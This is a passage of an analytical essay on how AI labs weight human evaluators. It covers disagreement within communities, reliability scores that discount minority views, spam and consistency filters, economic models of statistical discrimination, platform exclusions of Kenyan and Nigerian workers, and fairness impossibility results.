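One response is to give more say to the people a text is about. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms it, because they have the relevant experience and would suffer the harm. This approach works best when members mostly agree.

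People from the same community often disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the insulted group have reclaimed as terms of friendship or pride. They recruited through networks for Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women who work in AI. For each of three slurs, six to nine people from the community it insults judged 100 posts. They said whether each post was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether a moderation system should report it.

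The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Researchers consider 0.80 or above high. Alpha never rose above 0.33 on any question for any slur. When the evaluators imagined an author from their own community, alpha on whether to report the post was between 0.17 and 0.20. For the n-word, when they imagined an outsider as the author, it was −0.06. That last figure is hard to interpret because alpha can also be close to zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

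Some of the disagreement was about what a post meant. Two people gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Some posts with the f-slur used the word in its British sense, a cigarette. More context would have settled cases like these. But some of the seven evaluators who were interviewed traced their views to how they had grown up and where they had heard the word, and more context would not change those views.

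The samples were tiny and the participants were unusually well informed about AI, but a few people are enough to show that members of a community can disagree. If the laboratory let one Black evaluator decide every post containing the n-word, the verdicts would depend heavily on which evaluator it chose.

### How a score built on agreement discounts a minority

Suppose the laboratory scores everyone against the majority. Of its questions, 70% are about doses and 30% are about jokes about religion. Most evaluators are secular and a few are religious. Everyone is equally careful and gives the right answer by their own group's standard 90% of the time. The groups share a standard for doses, but their standards always give opposite answers on the jokes.

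A member of the majority matches the majority's standard on 90% of all items. A member of the minority matches it on 90% of the doses, but on only 10% of the jokes, when she slips and picks the answer she didn't mean to give. Her score is

$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$$

The log-odds formula then gives each majority member a weight of 2.20 and each minority member a weight of 0.66. On a panel of four majority members and one minority member, her share of the total weight is

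$$\frac{0.66}{4\times2.20+0.66}\approx 7\%$$

With equal weights, she would have 20% of the influence. She has lost almost two-thirds of that, though she is no less careful than her colleagues. The size of the loss depends on how many items are contested.

| Share of items that are contested | Score of a minority member | Share of the weight on a panel of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.90 | 20% |
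| 10% | 0.82 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.66 | 7% |
| 40% | 0.58 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0% |

When 50% of the items are contested, the formula gives her the same weight as someone who tosses a coin. Gentler formulas reduce her weight less. When 30% are contested, Li and Liu's preferred weight leaves her with 9%, and weights proportional to the score itself, as in RGPO, leave her with about 15%.

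A longer track record doesn't help her. More gold questions corrected the mistake when the laboratory underestimated a good evaluator because of a group average, but here they only make the laboratory surer of the 0.66.

The low weight also applies to her answers on the dose questions, where she is as accurate as anyone else, so the laboratory loses good evidence and a patient could in principle be harmed. The laboratory could fix this by keeping separate scores for doses and jokes, as recommended in the definition of reliability. Her score on doses would return to 0.90, but her score on jokes would fall to 0.10, which has a log-odds weight of −2.20. Each time she called a joke demeaning, the formula would count her vote as strong evidence that the joke was fine.

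Giving the minority more seats doesn't solve the problem either. Say the laboratory notices that religious evaluators know more about pilgrimages, and sends the jokes to a panel of three religious and two secular evaluators. If it weights them by the single scores from the mixed pool, the three religious evaluators have a combined weight of 1.99, so one secular evaluator outweighs all three.

This can happen even if nobody declares the majority right. Procedures such as Dawid–Skene and MACE infer the answers from the votes, and in a pool like this one the inferred answers would normally match the majority's standard. A model that infers a separate answer for each group can avoid the error.

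Real groups don't divide this neatly. If only half of the religious evaluators held the minority standard, that half would score 0.66 and the rest 0.90. A laboratory that used individual track records would discount the dissenters, including any secular evaluators who shared their view. But religious evaluators would average 0.78 as a group, and a laboratory that started religious newcomers at that average would also discount those who agreed with the majority.

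A laboratory that keeps only one winning answer per question can lose views even if it doesn't weight evaluators by reliability. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so people can defend either date. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 prompts about local issues. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that a majority accepted.

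In Chua and colleagues' study, 79% of prompts had two or more answers accepted by a majority of participants, which shows that people often find more than one answer acceptable. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that several cultural viewpoints coexist, but the figure alone doesn't show that. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers accepted by a majority. The evidence for different viewpoints has to come from the reasons participants wrote down, some of which refer to local practice or culture.

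### What a spam filter removes

Developers have good reason to look for people who disagree with everyone else, because some are spammers who answer without reading the questions. To find out whom filters for disagreement catch, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, needed data on contested questions with spammers already identified by other means. They considered 22 datasets and could use only two.

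| | DICES conversations | Survey of Mechanical Turk workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 350 conversations, judged safe, unsafe or unsure | 16 questions about crowd work, on a 7-point scale |
| People | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

They compared three ways of scoring people from their answers alone: MACE, average agreement with everyone else (corrected for chance), and CrowdTruth. CrowdTruth also rewards agreement but penalizes dissent less on items where many people disagree. For each method, they removed the lowest scorers a few at a time and checked who had been removed.

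In the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter sorted spammers from honest people better than removing no one. MACE and average agreement did slightly better than removing no one on DICES, but only while they removed few people, and they did best at 2 to 4%. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, they were removing honest people with unusual opinions. The average answers in both collections drifted away from those of the honest evaluators, and the answers usually became less varied, most of all with CrowdTruth.

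A 5% limit allows the laboratory to remove only six people from DICES and ten from the survey. Even if all of them were spammers, 13 of the 19 spammers would remain in DICES and 30 of the 40 in the survey.

Filters of this kind work well against people who answer at random, as Fleisig and colleagues confirmed with artificial spammers. They failed here because most of the real spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out were less random than honest evaluators, as they tended to repeat the same answer. Just over 60% of the honest ratings in DICES were "safe", so someone who clicks "safe" every time agrees with most honest ratings. An honest evaluator with unusual views can easily score lower. MACE can do better because it allows for people with a fixed answering habit. It caught every artificial spammer of this type on DICES, but not in the survey.

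The finding about repeated answers is partly circular. Aroyo and colleagues identified the DICES spammers partly because some of them gave every conversation the same label, so it's unsurprising that the spammers identified there gave repetitive answers. The researchers also looked for people who worked suspiciously fast, by counting how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds per conversation.

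Those checks don't penalize anyone for holding a minority view, but they can still affect groups unequally. According to the published counts, the checks removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women. They removed none of the 22 Latine evaluators and between 17 and 21% of every other racial group. The men may have been more careless, or a few of them may just have read quickly, and we can't tell which from the counts.

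Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining answer patterns with other evidence, such as working times and test questions with obvious answers. The laboratory's dose questions would work well as test questions. An evaluator who gets them right is evidently reading the questions, so the laboratory can take her unpopular verdict on a joke seriously.

### When an answer isn't an opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the votes careful people cast on contested items are not real opinions. I have so far assumed that they are. The paper draws on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many respondents had no opinion and produced one because they were asked.

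The same person can also give inconsistent ratings to AI answers and requests. In a public collection called PRISM, one person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" three times on a 100-point scale, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In another collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing. Across all pairs of equivalent requests, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

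It makes no sense to protect an answer as a minority view if it changes whenever the wording does. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated identical material at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had made one up on the spot, from whatever came to mind, in another 32%. In 9%, the person seemed to have misunderstood the task. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These percentages cover only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't measure how many judgements overall reflect no real preference.

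In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent evaluators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the evaluators also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined verdict more lenient. Part of this could come from the scale, though. If a person rates nearly everything between 90 and 100, their ratings will rarely be 15 points apart, so harsh evaluators will look consistent whether or not they read carefully.

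Their test has one large advantage over the spam filters, because it compares people only with themselves. The Catholic evaluator who always finds jokes about pilgrims demeaning would pass it, however few people agree with her. But so would someone who gives every item the same score, as Fleisig and colleagues found identifiable spammers tend to do. The laboratory can catch such spammers by adding pairs in which one item is plainly worse than the other. The test also can't detect that people understand a word like "helpful" differently if each of them applies their own meaning consistently.

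Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables together explained little or none of the differences in evaluators' consistency, so these traits were no use for identifying inconsistent evaluators in advance. To find them, the laboratory would have to ask each person some questions more than once, which costs money. Nobody yet knows how many repeats are enough, or whether a reward model trained on the judgements left after filtering for consistency would be any better.

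## How low weights can make themselves true

So far, an evaluator's weight has depended on how she judges, but the weight can also affect how she judges or what the laboratory learns about her judgment. People may not bother to learn a job in which their answers count for little. A group that gets no work can't build a track record. When the laboratory scores evaluators against a weighted vote, the weights affect which answers count as correct. In each case, the laboratory can start with a mistaken prediction about a group and end up with data that support it.

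### When learning the job doesn't pay

Phelps took differences between groups as given. In 1973 another economist, Kenneth Arrow, showed how they could arise between groups that start out identical. In his model, as Fang and Moro present it, people can acquire a skill at a cost that varies from person to person but is distributed the same way in each group. An employer has to pay for a test to find out whether a worker has the skill.

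Suppose skilled work is worth $60 and each test costs $10. If half of a group is skilled, an employer tests two people on average to find one skilled worker, so competition between employers brings the skilled wage to $40. If a quarter of the group is skilled, finding one takes four tests on average, and the wage is $20. If unskilled work pays $10, learning the skill raises a person's wage by $30 in the first case and $10 in the second. Suppose also that in both groups half the people can learn the skill for $30 or less, and a quarter can learn it for $10 or less. Then whichever of the two shares employers expect to be skilled, that same share of the group will find the skill worth learning.

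Fang and Moro point out a flaw in the model. An unskilled person who takes a skilled job earns nothing after the test, so nobody unskilled should apply. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, avoid this by fixing the pay for each job and making the test noisy. Their model runs as follows:

1. Each person decides whether to pay the cost of becoming qualified. Costs are spread in the same way in both groups.
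2. Everyone takes a test, on which qualified people tend to score higher, but not always.
3. The employer sees each person's score and group, and gives the better job to anyone above a cut-off. It sets a higher cut-off for a group in which it believes fewer people are qualified.
4. The outcome is stable if the cut-offs lead exactly as many people to qualify as the employer believed.

For evaluators, the skill could be a thorough knowledge of the laboratory's guidelines. Say that learning them costs people anything from nothing to $100 in time, spread evenly, and that admission to better-paid work is worth $100. The test has three results, as in one of Coate and Loury's own examples. Half of those who learnt the guidelines pass, and the other half get an unclear result. Of those who didn't, a quarter get an unclear result and the rest fail. A bad evaluator costs the laboratory four times what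 a good one brings in, so it admits people with unclear results only if at least 80% of them have learnt the guidelines. If $\pi$ is the share of the whole group who learnt them, the share among unclear results is

$$\frac{0.5\,\pi}{0.5\,\pi+0.25\,(1-\pi)}$$

This reaches 80% when $\pi$ is two-thirds. Suppose the laboratory believes that $\pi$ is 75% in group A and 50% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
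| --- | --- | --- |
| People with unclear results | admitted | rejected |
| Chance of admission after learning the guidelines | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of admission without learning them | 25% | 0% |
| Value of learning them | $75 | $50 |
| Share who learn them | 75% | 50% |

Both beliefs come true. Any starting belief below two-thirds would have led to group B's outcome, and any belief above it to group A's. A laboratory that checks its records will find that group B really is less reliable, and it may wrongly conclude that group B's members are less able. Group B and the laboratory would be better off if group B had group A's outcome, and group A would lose nothing. In a later model by Moro and Norman, which Fang and Moro also describe, the groups' interests conflict because each group has less reason to acquire a skill when many members of the other group have it.

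Requiring equal admission rates may or may not help. In the example, the laboratory admits 81% of group A and 25% of group B. It could comply by also admitting people in group B with unclear results, after which 75% of group B would learn the guidelines and the groups would be alike. But if it still expects few people in group B to learn them, it may also admit two-thirds of those who fail. Learning the guidelines then raises a person's chance of admission only from 75% to 100%, so only 25% of group B learn them, fewer than before. Coate and Loury call such an outcome patronising. With these numbers, the laboratory would choose this approach only if group B makes up at most one evaluator in fifteen, because admitting people who fail does it a lot of harm. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the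 good outcome with experimental subjects. Where the theory predicted the patronising outcome, subjects invested more than predicted.

Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz had found a simpler route to unequal skill in 1983. In their model, which Fang and Moro summarise, a person's skill is $a+bX$, where $a$ is talent, $X$ is effort spent on learning, and the effort costs $cX^2/2$. Pay equals Phelps's estimate, so it rises by only $\gamma$ for each extra point on the test. The best choice of effort is therefore

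$$X^*=\gamma\,\frac{b}{c}$$

In the earlier language example, awkward wording lowered $\gamma$ from 0.5 for native speakers to 0.2 for non-native speakers. Non-native speakers would then put in two-fifths as much effort as native speakers. Here a noisier test lowers a group's average skill and therefore its average pay, whereas in Phelps's model it left average pay unchanged. Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, the groups differ from the start in how well the test measures them, and a better-worded test would remove the problem.

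These models describe workers in general. They apply to evaluators only if the evaluators know or suspect that the laboratory discounts their group, and only if their pay or access to work depends on that discount. If the laboratory keeps its weights secret and pays everyone the same, a low weight gives nobody a reason to learn less.

### When a group gets no work

Even if people learn the job regardless, the laboratory may never find out that they have. Suppose everyone in a small group of applicants is right about doses 80% of the time. The laboratory tests the group on 20 gold questions in total and will hire from it only if at least 15 answers are right. The group will miss that mark about one time in five, and the laboratory will then never see another answer from it that could correct the underestimate. A group whose members are right only 70% of the time will reach the mark about two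 times in five, but the laboratory will then hire from it, see its mistakes and soon correct the overestimate.

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, built a model of this. Employers take turns to hire one worker each from a fresh set of candidates, and they share what they learn about everyone they hire. They predict a candidate's skill $y$ from a visible characteristic $x$, such as a test score:

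$$y=x\,\theta_g+\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_g$ is the amount of skill that goes with each point of $x$ in group $g$, and $\varepsilon$ is luck. The true $\theta_g$ is the same for both groups, but the employers don't know this and estimate $\theta_g$ separately for each group. No employer is prejudiced, and each hires the candidate who looks best. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a decision-maker learns only about the options it tries.

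Whether employers recover from an unlucky start depends on how many candidates each group has. If one candidate from each group applies for every job, the majority candidate will sometimes be weak enough for the underrated minority candidate to win. The employers then learn more about the minority, and the loss per hire, compared with always choosing the best person, shrinks towards zero. If each minority candidate competes with many majority candidates, at least one of them nearly always looks better. Komiyama and Noda prove that with more than $\log_2 N$ majority candidates per job, or about ten for 1,000 hires, there is a substantial risk that $N$ employers never hire from the minority again. In their simulations, with two minority candidates for every job, this was rare with two majority candidates and became more common with 10, 30 and 100.

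They propose paying employers to hire from groups about which little is known. The subsidy for a candidate is the gap between the highest plausible estimate of that person's skill and the best estimate, so it falls as data accumulate. Ending the subsidy once the gap is small enough makes the scheme much cheaper, and employers then keep learning because candidates vary. They also studied the Rooney Rule, introduced in American football for hiring senior staff, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. The rule prevents the lock-out if interviews are informative. But if each employer can interview only two people, it sometimes keeps out a majority candidate who is actually better, and this loss continues for as long as the rule does. In a simulation of 1,000 hires, dropping the rule after the first 100 produced a smaller loss than keeping it throughout.

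The employers in this model need a subsidy because each hires only once and others benefit from what it learns. The laboratory hires repeatedly and keeps the benefit, so it has a reason to give a little-known group some work even without a subsidy.

The kind of news the laboratory gets about the people it already employs also matters. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm gives a task to one of two workers, one of whom looks very slightly better at first. If the firm learns only from successes, the favoured worker soon loses the lead unless they succeed, and the two workers have almost the same prospects. If it learns only from failures, the favoured worker keeps the task until something goes wrong, and the other may never get a turn. A laboratory that rechecks its regular evaluators only when a client complains is learning from failures.

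Some evidence for such traps comes from ordinary workplaces. Onuchic cites an experiment by Lepage in which employers formed biased beliefs from their experience with earlier workers. Benson and Lepage examined the records of a large American retailer, and their results suggest that managers there formed biased beliefs about racial groups in the same way. Managers who rely on memory may be more prone to this than a laboratory that keeps records, but those records don't help it judge people it has never hired.

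### Platforms that shut out whole countries

Excluding a country gives everyone in it a weight of zero. In March 2024 Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan from its platform Remotasks, according to Gold, who cites the news outlet Rest of World. The closure alone doesn't show whether the company doubted the workers' accuracy, worried about fraud or had an unrelated commercial motive.

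The effects are better documented. Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, describes the platform as popular among young unemployed Kenyans and people in low-paid jobs. The Standard's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* quotes an X user who lost a side job and a balance of $45. Data Workers' Inquiry, which publishes workers' accounts of data work, reports larger losses. Some workers couldn't withdraw their earnings. The payment service AirTM then froze their accounts, citing claims that they had obtained the money improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. Remotasks permanently closed the workers' accounts on its own platform on 9 March.

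Some Kenyans went on working under other people's names. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as the owner of an account with Outlier, a sister company of Remotasks, and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya responded. They said they bypassed the location checks by routing their connections through home internet addresses abroad. One had been using a Canadian account, whose owner let him keep half the pay. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud. Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts.

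This trade could distort any later comparison between countries. When a Kenyan does good work on a Canadian account, the correct answers count towards Canada's average, but if Outlier detects the arrangement, the fraud counts against Kenya. No one has shown that a platform calculates its averages this way. Exclusion also isn't the only cause of the trade, since AlgorithmWatch found people in countries with low pay rates buying access to accounts that pay Western rates. But a company that excludes a country and later checks its fraud records would find support for its decision, whatever its original reason.

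### When the consensus sets the weights

The laboratory can create a similar loop without turning anyone away. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, describes a system that sorts items on shop receipts into categories for price statistics. Human assessors vote on whether an item belongs in a category, and the system adds up their votes:

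$$O=\sum_a r_a v_a$$

Here $v_a$ is assessor $a$'s vote, $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and $r_a$ is the assessor's weight, which starts at 1. The sign of $O$ decides the answer. The system then adds 0.1 to the weight of everyone who voted for that answer, up to a maximum of 2, and subtracts 0.1 from everyone else's, down to a minimum of 0.

Most receipt items have a right answer. Suppose the laboratory applied the same rule to jokes about religion, with six evaluators from one group and four from another, and the two groups always disagreed.

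| Jokes judged so far | Weight of each person in the larger group | Weight of each person in the smaller group | Smaller group's share of the total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 31% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 22% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 14% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

After ten jokes the smaller group has no say. The larger group would have won all ten votes anyway, so the weights haven't yet changed a verdict. The weights can change one when two members of the larger group side with the smaller group about a joke. Those six people out of ten would win with equal weights, but after the groups have disagreed about only four jokes, the six lose by 5.6 to 5.2. The system then counts all six as wrong and lowers their weights.

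A prediction about a group can decide the outcome if the groups are the same size. Suppose each group has five people, and the laboratory starts each member of one group at a weight of 0.9 because it expects them to be slightly less reliable. That group loses the first vote by 4.5 to 5, loses every vote after it, and has no weight left after nine jokes. If the laboratory had started the other group at 0.9 instead, that group would have lost all its weight.

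The loop is weaker when most questions aren't contested, because everyone regains weight by agreeing on the rest. In the earlier pool, where 30% of the questions were jokes, a careful member of the minority agreed with the majority's standard 66% of the time. Under this rule her weight would rise more often than it fell and settle at about 1.9, close to everyone else's. On a panel with four majority members she would keep about 19% of the influence, compared with 7% under the log-odds formula. But if the laboratory kept a separate weight for jokes, she would soon have almost no influence on how they were judged.

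The same upward drift makes the rule poor at its intended job. Beskorovainyi simulated a pool in which five assessors were right 85 to 97% of the time, five were right 58 to 72% of the time, and two did no better than chance. The first two groups both ended with a median weight of 2. With three votes per item, the rule was no more accurate than a simple majority, and with seven it gained about two percentage points. The Dawid–Skene method beat the majority by six to seven points. So the rule hardly separates good assessors from mediocre ones, but it can silence people who disagree on most of the questions it covers.

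Beskorovainyi warns of a different feedback loop. In the production system, an AI model eventually joins the vote as another assessor with its own weight, and could reinforce its own errors. He suggests giving the model a lower maximum weight and reserving some items for humans alone, but tested neither. A minority's loss of weight follows from the published formula, but nobody has reported it happening in that system.

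### Competition and cheap tests

An economist might reply that false beliefs cost the laboratory money. If it turns away good evaluators, a competitor can hire them, do better work and take its clients. Onuchic traces this argument to Arrow, who used it against the idea that prejudiced employers could survive for long in a competitive market.

For this to work, some competitor has to hold different beliefs or be willing to experiment, and it has to profit from what it learns. In Komiyama and Noda's model everyone shares the same data, so an employer who takes a chance on the minority bears the cost while all the others learn from it. Excluded workers also have to be able to find the competitor. Onuchic describes a 1995 model by Black in which looking for work takes time and some employers refuse to hire Black workers. Because those workers expect a longer search, they accept lower offers,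 so even unprejudiced employers pay them less, and prejudiced employers can stay in business.

Competition does even less to correct a belief that has already come true. In Coate and Loury's model, a new employer who applied group A's cut-off to group B would find that too many of the people it admitted were unqualified. It couldn't persuade more of group B to qualify, because people decide before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury note that a single employer dealing with its own workers is better placed, because it can try different standards and see how people respond. The laboratory could do this if evaluators learnt its guidelines only after joining. In Nigeria, competition seems to have achieved little so far. In May 2026, more than two years after the Remotasks closure, Okeke reported in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that the most valuable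 platforms still shut Nigerians out.

Cheap testing is a stronger remedy, provided the laboratory lets everyone take the test. Twenty more gold questions would correct the weights of most groups that had an unlucky first trial. Accurate tests also restore the incentive to learn the guidelines. If the three-result test always distinguished people who had learnt them from those who hadn't, learning them would be worth $100 to everyone, and the gap between groups A and B would disappear. But low cost alone isn't enough. In a model by Echenique and Li, which Onuchic cites, an employer chooses how closely to examine each group, and cheaper information can widen the skills gap between the majority and the minority. A test also can't correct a weight that comes from disagreement about jokes. The laboratory can prevent that loss only by not scoring votes about jokes against the consensus.

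## Which kinds of fairness are at stake, and what the law says

Better tests would make the laboratory's weights more accurate, but accurate weights can still be unfair. Their fairness depends on who might be wronged and on which of several reasonable standards the laboratory has to meet. The law enforces some of these standards, though it protects employees much better than the contractors who do most of this work.

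### Who can be treated unfairly

An evaluator can lose pay, work or standing, and a group can lose influence over the finished chatbot. The chatbot's users can get worse answers, although they never took a test and don't know who the evaluators were.

These harms can occur separately. If the laboratory pays everyone the same but secretly ignores what religious evaluators think of jokes about religion, no evaluator loses money, but those views don't shape the chatbot. If it instead dismisses half of its religious evaluators and doubles the weight of the other half, the group keeps its influence, but the people dismissed lose their income. Users have different interests from evaluators. A parent who asks about a syrup dose mainly wants the right number and has little reason to mind which evaluators supplied it, while a Catholic who asks about the pilgrim joke may care a lot about which evaluators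 shaped the answer.

### Five standards

To keep the definitions simple, we assume that every evaluator is either good or poor at dose questions and belongs to one of two groups, A or B. The laboratory sees only a test result $s$ and gives each evaluator a weight $w$.

- Ignoring group membership: people with the same test result get the same weight, so $w=f(s)$.
- Equal weight for equal reliability: good evaluators get the same average weight in both groups, and so do poor ones. In symbols, $E[w\mid \text{good},A]=E[w\mid \text{good},B]$, and likewise for poor evaluators.
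- Scores that mean the same in each group: among people with the same result, the share who are good is the same in both groups, so $P(\text{good}\mid s,A)=P(\text{good}\mid s,B)$.
- Equal rates of wrongful exclusion: good evaluators fail the test equally often in both groups, so $P(\text{fail}\mid \text{good},A)=P(\text{fail}\mid \text{good},B)$.
- Equal group influence: the weights in each group add up to the same total, or to shares that the laboratory fixed in advance, such as each group's share of the population.

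A rule that ignores group membership can still give equally reliable evaluators different weights. If awkward wording lowers the scores of all non-native English speakers by five points, a rule that uses only scores will give them less weight than equally reliable native speakers.

Three of the standards depend on which evaluators are actually good, so they apply only to questions with right answers. If the laboratory defined a "good" judge of the pilgrim joke as someone who agrees with its staff, its scores could mean the same thing in each group while religious evaluators had almost no say. Equal group influence and ignoring group membership still make sense for the joke, because neither depends on a correct answer.

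### A conflict in numbers

Each group has 100 people, and the laboratory gives them all the same test. In every group, 90% of good evaluators and 30% of poor ones pass.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good evaluators | 80 | 50 |
| Poor evaluators | 20 | 50 |
| Good evaluators who pass | 72 | 45 |
| Poor evaluators who pass | 6 | 15 |
| Good evaluators wrongly excluded | 10% | 10% |
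| Share of those who pass who are good | 92% | 75% |

Good evaluators are equally likely to pass the test in both groups, but an evaluator who passes is less likely to be good if they are from group B. A good evaluator is three times as likely to pass as a poor one, so a pass triples the odds that someone is good. Those odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1 in group A, and from 1:1 to 3:1 in group B.

The laboratory could make those who pass equally likely to be good evaluators in both groups by setting a higher cut-off for group B. Suppose the higher cut-off passes 48% of good evaluators and 4% of poor ones. Then 24 good and 2 poor evaluators from group B pass, so 92% of those who pass are good, the same as in group A. But the laboratory now turns away 52% of the good evaluators in group B, compared with 10% in group A.

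It could instead admit everyone and weight each person by their probability of being good. If it takes group into account, people who pass get a weight of 0.92 in group A and 0.75 in group B, and people who fail get 0.36 and 0.13. Good evaluators then have an average weight of 0.87 in group A and 0.69 in group B. If it ignores group, everyone who passes gets 0.85 and everyone who fails gets 0.21. Good evaluators then average 0.78 in both groups, but the weights are lower than the actual probability of being good in group A and higher in group B.

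To give the groups equal influence, each vote from group B would also have to count 1.3 times, because group A has 78 votes and group B has 60 when each person who passes gets one. When the question is about doses, this gives extra influence to a group in which a quarter of those who passed are poor evaluators. But nobody has shown that group B's votes on the pilgrim joke are worse.

### Why better statistics can't remove the conflict

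Researchers proved in two independent papers, from 2016 and 2017, that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. They were responding to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label meant the same for both races, because black and white defendants given that label reoffended at similar rates.

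Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. Applied to evaluators, the first is that scores are accurate as probabilities within each group, so that 70% of those with a score of 0.7 are good. The second is that good evaluators have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that poor evaluators do too. The paper proves that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups contain the same share of good evaluators. The result applies to any method, including human judgement. It also holds approximately, so a method that nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly perfect prediction or groups with nearly equal shares of good evaluators.

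Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for pass-or-fail decisions with one line of algebra. In the laboratory's terms, let $p$ be the share of a group who are good and $v$ the share of those who pass who are good. Then

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{poor})=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})$$

For group B this gives $1\times\frac{0.25}{0.75}\times 0.9=0.3$, as it should. If people who pass are equally likely to be good evaluators in both groups, and good evaluators pass equally often in both, the only term on the right that differs is $p/(1-p)$, which is 4 in group A and 1 in group B. Poor evaluators in group A must therefore pass four times as often as those in group B.

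*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes an exception for methods that never make one of the two kinds of error. If no poor evaluator passes, everyone who passes is good, whichever group they belong to, and good evaluators can still fail at the same rate in both groups. A laboratory with many more applicants than jobs could come close to this with a very hard test, but the test would reject many good evaluators from both groups.

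A more accurate test also helps. If it passed 98% of good evaluators and 2% of poor ones, 99.5% of those who passed in group A would be good, compared with 98% in group B, so the gap would shrink from 17 points to less than two. Under the theorems, some gap remains, but the laboratory can make it too small to matter by asking more dose questions.

Until then the laboratory has to choose, and employers and applicants will tend to choose differently. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that decision-makers care more about what a pass indicates about an applicant, while applicants care more about error rates, particularly when their choices affect whether they qualify, as in Coate and Loury's model. With the single test, becoming a good evaluator raises anyone's chance of passing by 60 percentage points. The higher cut-off for group B reduces this to 44 points for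 its members, so they would have less reason to improve.

### Proxies

A rule can still affect groups differently after the group label is deleted from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the scoring rule has no access to anyone's group, and point out that it can still be biased between groups. Other facts can stand in for the missing label. A worker's location suggests their nationality, and their dialect may suggest their ethnicity or class. The Microsoft patent's list of worker attributes included ethnic background and gender, along with languages and hobbies, which would carry some of the same information.

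Suppose 20% of group A and 60% of group B work on a phone, and the device has no effect on how well anyone judges. Then 75% of phone users belong to group B. Using the shares of good evaluators above, 57.5% of phone users are good, compared with 70% of computer users. A program trained without the group label will still learn to rate phone users lower. This includes good phone users from group A, who did not contribute to the difference between the groups.

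Dropping the device from the data would fix this example, but real traits often predict reliability for two reasons at once. A small screen can make a long answer hard to read, and phone users may also differ from computer users in age or income. Similarly, somebody who answers quickly may be careless, very experienced or reading in their first language. The laboratory can separate these reasons by giving people from different groups gold questions on the same device or with the same time limit, and comparing their results.

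### Who fails attention checks

An attention check is a question that tests whether someone is reading, such as an instruction to choose "strongly agree" regardless of their opinion. Researchers who run online surveys often discard the answers of people who fail. Failing is a behaviour, but it can also correlate with group membership.

Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention varied with respondents' age, gender, education, device and survey experience. They warn that removing inattentive people is therefore likely to bias the sample, and recommend shortening questions so that more people read them properly. In American surveys, young, Black, male and less educated respondents have tended to fail attention checks more often, although the differences are usually modest and vary between studies.

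The design of an attention check can cause some of the failures. In a YouGov survey that 61% of people answered on a mobile device, removing a line break from the check significantly improved the pass rate among people with small screens. This held after YouGov controlled for age, race, gender and education. Younger, poorer and less educated people are more likely to answer on phones, so a badly placed line break would have caused more of them to be excluded.

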